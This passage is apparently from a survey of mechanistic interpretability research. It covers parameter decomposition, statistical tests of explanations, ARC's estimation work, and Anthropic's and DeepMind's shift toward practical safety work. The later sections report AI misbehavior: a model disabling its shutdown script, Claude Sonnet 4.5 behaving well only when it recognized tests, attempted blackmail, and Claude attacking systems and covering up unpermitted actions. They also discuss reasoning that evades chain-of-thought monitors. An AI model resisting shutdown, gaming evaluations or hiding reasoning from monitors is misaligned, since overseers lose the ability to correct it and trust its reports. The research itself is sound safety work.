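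The mixture-of-experts design probably also makes neurons look more selective than they are. The strongest activations of an expert's neurons fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It did find that once the shared expert is counted, that model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, or 12% if all of them are ranked together, which is still quite sparse. These counts don't measure whether the neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to check Cammarata's 90%.

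The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability in order to anticipate behavior nobody had seen before. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on nonsense, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks, or a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests checking whether an explanation helps you predict the model's behavior more than the prompt does. Mixed neurons would do the most harm on unusual inputs, where concepts that almost never occur together might both appear, and an average over ordinary text would barely reflect that harm.

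New evidence also supports learned features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features, some more common than others. If so, a small dictionary should recover the most common features, and a larger one should recover those plus some rarer ones. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Many items in the small dictionaries reappeared in all the larger ones, and large enough dictionaries contained both general features and their more specific versions. These results conflict with the splitting and instability that other researchers found in language models that generate text, perhaps because the models are of different kinds.

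*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) requires a basic unit to explain the model's activity accurately and to stay clear when the text changes. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both conditions.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Finding good units for activations would still not explain the weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect list of features, there would still be interference weights between unrelated features, which a reader could mistake for parts of a circuit.

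One small step is to decompose single neurons without running the model. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare a neuron's weights with every word in the vocabulary. For a neuron with one coherent concept, a few words score extremely high and the rest score near zero. Their method rotates the weights of other neurons until it finds directions with the same pattern.

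Parameter decomposition is more ambitious. It tries to split all of a network's weights into parts, each of which the network needs on only a few inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each subcomponent of the weight matrix reads the input along one direction vᵢ and writes the result along one direction uᵢ. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

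Many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so parameter decomposition needs a way to choose among them. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, and usually only one of them is nonzero. The first way to split the layer uses one subcomponent for each number. The second uses one subcomponent that reads the sum of the two numbers and writes half of it to both outputs, and another that reads their difference and writes half of it to the first output and minus half to the second. On the input (5, 0), the first split needs only one subcomponent, while the second needs both, since (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −2.5) add up to (5, 0). Parameter decomposition selects the first split because it uses fewer subcomponents on most inputs.

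The training procedure works as follows:

1. For each input, a small auxiliary network predicts the importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it).
2. The procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
3. It runs the network with these altered weights and penalizes any change in the output.
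4. It also penalizes high importance values, and any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

Random shrinking requires that an unused subcomponent make no difference to the output, whether it is present, absent or half present. If two subcomponents did nearly the same job, leaving the supposedly unused one on would add nearly the same output a second time and make the result wrong. Transcoders have no such requirement, which helps explain why their units can split into near-duplicates that are active on different inputs.

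An earlier method by Braun and colleagues had the same aim, but each part it produced was as large as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many parts each input would use. The 2025 version recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks that Bushnaq and colleagues tried, including two that were too hard for the earlier method. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival approach that looks for directions in the weights by reconstructing the gradients for individual examples rather than the weights themselves.

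Random tests can miss a harmful combination of ablations, because the errors from many partly removed pieces may happen to cancel. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the most damaging combination and trained the subcomponents to withstand it. That robustness lets researchers join explanations of different inputs into a larger one, since restoring a part that one input doesn't need won't change what the model does on that input.

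They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For the same number of active parts, the subcomponents generally reproduced the model's output better than transcoders did. The subcomponents were also about as interpretable and showed less splitting.

The most useful results concern attention, which attribution graphs mostly leave out. The subcomponents in attention layers typically span several heads. One query subcomponent responds to some forms of "to be". Together with a key subcomponent, it forms a pair that detects "it" followed by such a verb, which helps to distinguish different uses of phrases like "it is" and "there is". The method can therefore explain why information moves as well as what information moves. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they edited the weights by hand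 to change how it predicts emotions.

The same company, Goodfire, published this paper in April and the case for neurons in the autumn. The April paper lists neurons among the units that don't always match a single computation. The two approaches are still closely related, because a neuron reads along fixed directions and writes along a fixed direction, so the neurons of an MLP layer already provide one way to split its matrices into simple parts. If neurons were the best units, parameter decomposition could in principle find them on its own. Its most convincing results so far come from a model hundreds of times smaller than those in which Cammarata finds clean neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave open whether separate mechanisms exist in networks of realistic size.

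## How can an explanation of a network be tested?

Researchers usually test an explanation of a neural network by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This can rule out a wrong explanation, but many other explanations often pass the same test. For one network with only six hidden neurons, researchers found tens of thousands of explanations that met the field's standards, most of them incompatible with one another.

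Researchers want to establish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation the network performs. They can't measure faithfulness directly without already knowing that computation, so they measure substitutes, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the network's answers when they switch off the rest of the network.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

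In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests it ran. A brain scan measures many small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 in every thousand will pass.

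Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that their own field makes similar mistakes. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The correlations would probably vanish after a standard correction, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it and a probe can still pick up which words occurred. The activations would then contain information about sentiment even though the network had not learned to recognize it.

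Sparse autoencoders can mislead in the same way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 dictionary items from each autoencoder. The study scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell which words in a text activated the item. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model and were further apart for small models.

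The dictionary items from random models seem to reflect regularities in the text that even untrained layers pass on. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. Most items from random models responded to only one word or a few, while items in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts should. The standard scores didn't measure this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, though they accept that autoencoders may still find it.

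The obvious remedy is to compare a result with random networks instead of with guessing. Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Probes for sentiment easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes could partly read the location of a place from the word embeddings alone, but the last layers added information that random layers did not.

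Random controls are cheap, and 20 are enough to get p below 0.05. They don't show which explanation of a trained network is right, however. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

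L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e predicts)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. One question might be what the network would output if a certain neuron were off. Researchers would report this error with its uncertainty, as a clinical trial does. More data reduces the uncertainty, but it can't help when two conflicting explanations answer every question equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper cause of unreliable results in interpretability.

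### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most precise commonly used definition of a correct explanation. It treats the explanation as a simple algorithm with intermediate steps, plus a mapping from each step's result to the place in the network where it is stored. The explanation is correct if changing a stored result in the network always has the same effect as changing that result in the algorithm.

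Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first and then c, or it might add b and c first and then a. Both algorithms always give the right sum, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore patch an intermediate value from a run on one input, x′, into a run on another, x. The explanation passes if, for all pairs of inputs,

network(x, with h taken from x′) = algorithm(x, with v taken from x′)

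where v is an intermediate value in the algorithm and h is the part of the network's activations that supposedly stores it.

Say the network has two hidden units, one equal to a + b and the other equal to c, and its output is their sum. The input x = (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6, and x′ = (4, 5, 7) gives 16.

| Value taken from the run on (4, 5, 7) | Output of the run on (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm that adds a and b first: a + b = 9 | 12 |
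| Algorithm that adds b and c first: b + c = 12 | 13 |
| Network: first hidden unit = 9 | 12 |
| Network: second hidden unit = 7 | 10 |
| Network: both hidden units | 16 |

The first hidden unit behaves exactly like the sum a + b. No swap gives 13, and in general none could, because the hidden layer has already combined a and b and no longer contains b + c. The test therefore correctly rejects the second algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

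The network could instead have three hidden units that copy a, b and c, and an output that adds all three at once. No unit stores a partial sum, but researchers usually allow a value to be spread over several units. They could change the first two units from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5, which raises their sum to 9 and keeps their difference the same. The output is then 12, as the first algorithm predicts. They could also change the last two from 2 and 3 to 5.5 and 6.5, which raises their sum to 12, and the output is 13, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass perfectly, although the network doesn't carry out either of them step by step.

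### Tens of thousands of explanations for six neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

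They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Of the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

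These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. Still, when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. That gives some hope for language models, which have far more to learn, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in them. In part of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits with the same search.

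In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that the choice of mapping can make the test meaningless. They proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important assumption is that each layer still contains enough information to tell all inputs apart. The adder that merges a and b violates it, which is why one algorithm failed there. When the assumption holds, the mapping can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's step itself, and choose new activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer.

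Such a mapping might exist in theory but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they tested determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. The two smallest models never learn this task, but a complex enough mapping reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every model size, even when the weights were random. In a separate task, judging whether pairs of numbers are equal, accuracy on a random network exceeded 80%. One algorithm for that task stayed near 50% with every mapping they tried, which they attribute to the mappings' limited capacity. So a mapping between any algorithm and any network exists in theory, but training doesn't always find it.

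### Restricting the mapping or accepting several answers

The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not perform complicated calculations on them. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. The accuracy of a linear mapping therefore depends at least partly on what the network has learned.

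But restricting the mappings to linear ones assumes in advance how networks represent concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores character counts along a curve, and a test restricted to single directions would misdescribe that mechanism. If researchers allow more complicated mappings to handle such cases, they have no principled point at which to stop. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it. Linear mappings don't guarantee a unique answer either, as the network that copies its three inputs shows.

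Another response is to test more interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two neurons both copy the same input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. A circuit containing only the first neuron reproduces the network's behavior perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only the second. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves these two tied and rejects the correct one, which includes both neurons. But if a researcher forces the first neuron on while the input is off, the network's output turns on, whereas it would stay off in the circuit with only the second neuron. Forcing the second neuron on rules out the other small circuit in the same way. GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind, since some heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the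 candidate circuits.

Some researchers don't think there has to be one right explanation. Physicists describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to predict and control behavior. That standard is reasonable for steering a model on familiar inputs but risky for predicting what it will do in a new situation, because explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input can make different ones there. The competing accounts of modular addition don't have this problem, because researchers can check every input.

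It may also be possible to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding that interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for doing this and demonstrates it on toy models and language models.

### Understanding that saves computation

By a stricter standard, an explanation should let someone work out how well a network performs with less computation than running it on inputs would take. An explanation that only sounds right does not reduce the computation needed.

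Gross and colleagues tried to meet this standard with proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP layer, that pick the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but even for four numbers below 64 there are about 17 million lists. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the network must answer correctly on many lists for the same reason. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. A program uses the weights and the explanation to compute a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. An explanation is better if this minimum is closer to the real accuracy and if the proof needs less computation.

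Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out many small remainders in the weights as noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they all do as much harm as possible. A hundred remainders of size 0.01 could add up to 1, though with random signs they would typically add up to only about 0.1. Because the guarantee must allow for 1, it can be useless even when the explanation is good.

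The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes, therefore aims for accurate estimates instead of proofs. It tries to outperform random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the network's structure rather than generalizing from examples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe it. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

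ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, if it has access to a suitable explanation roughly no longer than the network's own list of weights. In the time that 1/ε² runs would take, it should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

which is the error that sampling achieves on average. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the right number. To prevent this, the full conjecture requires one explanation to work for a whole family of randomly chosen questions about the network. *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk about ARC's research, presents the conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

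### From 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released a collection of tiny trained networks to show how far the field is from this standard. The center's *AlgZoo* discusses three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which contain the line where the inputs are equal, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in a thin wedge beside that line, which covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all cases, or one in 13,000. This is very close to the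 measured error rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of runs to find by sampling.

ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete, which it calls surprise accounting. The test measures in bits how much luck the explanation takes for granted, then adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. A check that had a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding by luck counts as 3 bits. For the smallest network the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the safe regions, and 22 for the two close matches. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this condition.

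A network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input is more or less fully understood by the same test. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one approximately stores the largest number so far, and others store the largest number excluding one recent input. Most of the other neurons had too many connections to untangle, and the small errors in the descriptions added up. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does, and said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

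### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) uses the weights of a random network without attention to estimate its average output, assuming normally distributed inputs. For one ReLU neuron whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average over ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

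Wu and colleagues carry a summary of the activations through a whole network, layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. The summary starts with the mean of each neuron's activation and how pairs of neurons vary together. To get a more accurate estimate, they add higher-order statistics called cumulants, which describe how the activations depart from a normal distribution.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough and the nonlinear functions are polynomials. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. The advantage was even larger for rare outputs. With about as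 much computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N to within 30%. It still often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimized the code.

A random network has learned nothing, so this result doesn't yet explain anything that training produces. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to update that information at every training step, but expects this to be much harder.

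Even complete success might not make networks understandable to people. ARC expects that an algorithm would use the explanations to make estimates, and that they could be as long as the network and just as unreadable. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also test a method on artificial data built from known features. In Heap and colleagues' test, sparse autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly when the dictionary was large enough and the penalty on activity was in the right range. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, most sparse autoencoder designs missed nearly all of the features. Such tests can reveal that a method fails under conditions it was supposed to handle. But the results depend heavily on how the artificial features are distributed, and nobody knows how the features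 in a language model are distributed, so success on artificial data doesn't show that a method works on a language model.

People can know what task a network performs without knowing how it does so. Méloux and colleagues knew that their network computed XOR but couldn't tell which way of computing XOR it used. Researchers do know the mechanism of a network they build by hand, but a trained network may solve the same task differently. ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the 16 neurons in a network trained on that task to the hand-built design.

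The 432-parameter network is a useful benchmark even though nobody supplied an answer with it. Anyone can measure its accuracy by running it many times, then check how close a mechanistic estimate comes to the measured accuracy and how much computation the estimate required. ARC suggests repeating the check on copies with noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess about one network doesn't count as an explanation.

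## Do the laboratories still aim for complete understanding?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat complete understanding of a neural network as the main goal of their interpretability research. DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar one a year later. Both now prioritize safety problems they can work on with today's models, even if most of each model stays unexplained.

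Other researchers still pursue the older goal of complete understanding. They include Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, and Nick Cammarata at Goodfire. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates the effort at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, had earlier reverse-engineered the modular addition network, which is about as complete an explanation as the field has. By late 2025 he and his team were disappointed with how little ambitious work of that kind, their own included, had achieved on large models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, list several obstacles:

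- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when a feature is spread over several layers.
- Learned dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers ablate one component, others may take over its job, so the experiment gives a misleading answer.
- Models increasingly write out long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold conversations, which allows much more complicated algorithms than a single pass through the network.
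- Networks trained to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading models.

The team also points to real successes, such as the discovery that models plan ahead when they write, and explanations of why particular models behaved deceptively. But researchers got these results with a very incomplete understanding of the models. The team argues that if partial understanding is already useful, researchers needn't wait for complete understanding.

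The models had also changed. By 2025 they sometimes recognized safety tests, cheated to earn rewards or resisted being shut down, so researchers could study these problems directly instead of speculating about them. Researchers had also learned to train a hidden goal into a model and then test whether colleagues could find it.

The team also thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, has a substantial chance of arriving within two to five years, and it especially values work that would be useful by then. It says it would keep roughly the same approach even if AGI were 20 years away, because research with quick feedback makes faster progress.

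Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. They don't call for an end to it, but they say the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on something else.

### Measuring progress on proxy tasks

The DeepMind team's main rule is to measure progress on a proxy task, an experiment with a clear result that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, the team wants to be able to judge how well aligned future models are. A step toward that is to stop models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. The proxy task is to try to suppress this behavior in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good if success on it would be convincing evidence of progress toward the goal.

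The rule came from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now regard this as a tactical mistake, because they could not tell how much a somewhat smaller reconstruction error mattered. They learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful prompts, where plain probes did better than the autoencoders.

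A second rule is to try the simplest method first. In one study, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of math problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them all, but it could disable the shutdown script. Sometimes it did so, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

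That is a good result for very little work, and changing the prompt tested the explanation properly. But the approach depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. The team readily accepts that much of its program isn't mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and doesn't much care about the label.

The standard of proof has also changed. Some researchers once hoped that interpretability would prove a model to be safe. DeepMind's team now has the narrower aim of determining whether a model that has done something harmful was scheming or confused. This requires evidence about one incident rather than a full account of the network.

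### The model that recognized its tests

The motivating example for DeepMind's new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, and the measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one.

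Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering. They found a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its basic form, the method works like this:

v = a(test prompt) − a(realistic prompt)

a′ = a − c·v

Here a(…) is the activation on each prompt, v is the difference between the two activations, and c sets how strongly to subtract v during the evaluation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that this partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and that the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

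No one had to explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognizes a test or how that recognition affects its choices. The field had put far more effort into sparse autoencoders, but the directions they produced did no better than the simple difference between the model's activations on two prompts.

In real use, the model could misbehave more or less than 8% of the time. The true rate could be higher because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower because pushing the activations in an unusual direction might itself cause bad behavior. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider this kind of side effect a core difficulty. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, so a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that the steering has worked. Researchers also can't pick the direction that produces the most misbehavior,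 because the measurement would then reflect their choice. They have to select a direction for how well it suppresses awareness, and only afterwards look at the misalignment rate.

Despite these doubts, the experiment showed that the 0% was untrustworthy, which is what Anthropic needed to know before release. The later J-lens experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on the same model supported this conclusion.

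### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models into readable parts and describe how those parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved substantially toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to obtain, but translating internal activity into text has proved tractable. The team also continues some basic science on how models think and generalize.

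One reason for the change is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Companies currently look for misbehavior largely by reading what a model outputs, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works less well if the model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown would be less dependable with such models.

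Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, and which parts of the situation led it to act. They vary the context, resample the model's responses and examine its activations. AI research agents have begun to locate components involved in some of these problems.

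Another reason is that Anthropic would like to anticipate, before it trains a model, when alignment training will generalize poorly. Lindsey writes that this happens often, so an attempt to shape Claude's character may change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools in production. They can catch problems that reading the output would miss, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

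This falls short of the goal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. When Lindsey's update appeared, less than a month before 2027, the team couldn't promise that. But a monitor can detect a problem without explaining the whole network. With its new priorities, the team has therefore stayed fairly close to Amodei's goal, though it has given up, at least for now, the method Anthropic had expected to use to reach it.

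### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of active dictionary items, each of which still needs a label. The tools that Anthropic now favors produce sentences instead. Researchers have developed two main versions, one that answers questions about an activation and one that describes it without needing a question.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the first, activation oracles, in December 2025. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's residual stream, add a question in ordinary English, and train the oracle to give the right answer. The training questions must have known answers. Researchers can ask what instructions the original model had received, ask whether a statement about a text is true, or have the oracle predict the words near the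 token an activation came from. The last task needs no human labels, because the answer is in the text.

The researchers then asked the oracle about things it had never seen in training. In one test, it had to name a secret word from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word without saying it. On all four of the study's main tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use the model's internals, and on three they were the best method overall. They could recover knowledge and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, even when the text the model was processing didn't mention them.

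An oracle can invent an answer because it always produces one, even when the activation contains little information about the question. It is a language model that has learned which answers are likely, so its guesses can be plausible. The question may also suggest the answer. An oracle asked what a model is hiding may name a secret even if there isn't one. Researchers can mark such guesses wrong during training, but in a real investigation nobody knows the right answer.

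Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer V, turns an activation a into a written description. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

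description = V(a)

â = R(description)

Training minimizes the squared difference between a and â. The setup resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the information has to pass through text instead of a short list of active features. Derivatives can't be carried back through a choice of words, so the researchers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

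The descriptions became more informative during training on all three models the researchers tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They could reveal a user's likely occupation, for example, when the conversation only hinted at it. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. They also had AI agents try to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

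But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. Suppose the verbalizer always described the activation for a formal apology as "a letter from a doctor". The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase back into the same activation, and the pair would score well with a false description. Smaller inventions can survive training even more easily. If a description correctly says that a passage is about Paris but wrongly adds that it comes from a travel guide, the false detail may barely change the rebuilt activation, so training does little to discourage it. Starting both models as copies of a language model makes them less likely to develop a private code, because both already use words in their normal sense, but it also makes the inventions sound natural.

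Like probes, both tools can also report information that the original model never used. A capable verbalizer might infer a user's occupation from scattered clues when the original model hadn't. Neither tool identifies the attention heads or neurons that produced the activation, so even a perfectly accurate description would be far from the complete account that Anthropic originally wanted.

### The case for understanding everything

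Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, within days of DeepMind's announcement. He argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behavior, such as that a model is well-meaning or that it is scheming. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and learn one fact at a time, or use a debugger that shows the program's whole state. The debugger often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer hadn't thought to check.

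Gao's other main argument is that future models may differ a lot from present ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, for example, subtracting one direction exposed the model's behavior, but nobody knows how the model recognizes tests, so nobody can say whether the same method will work on a successor that recognizes them differently. Gao also thinks ambitious work has useful feedback of its own, because researchers can measure whether a circuit is getting smaller while still doing the task.

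Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected to the way DeepMind's team chooses its projects. In his view, asking how a project will have an impact, and whether it will prove useful within ten years, steers people away from important science, which curiosity often drives. He pointed to Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo later clarified that he was mostly criticizing other kinds of AI safety research, which he considers less principled than pragmatic interpretability is.

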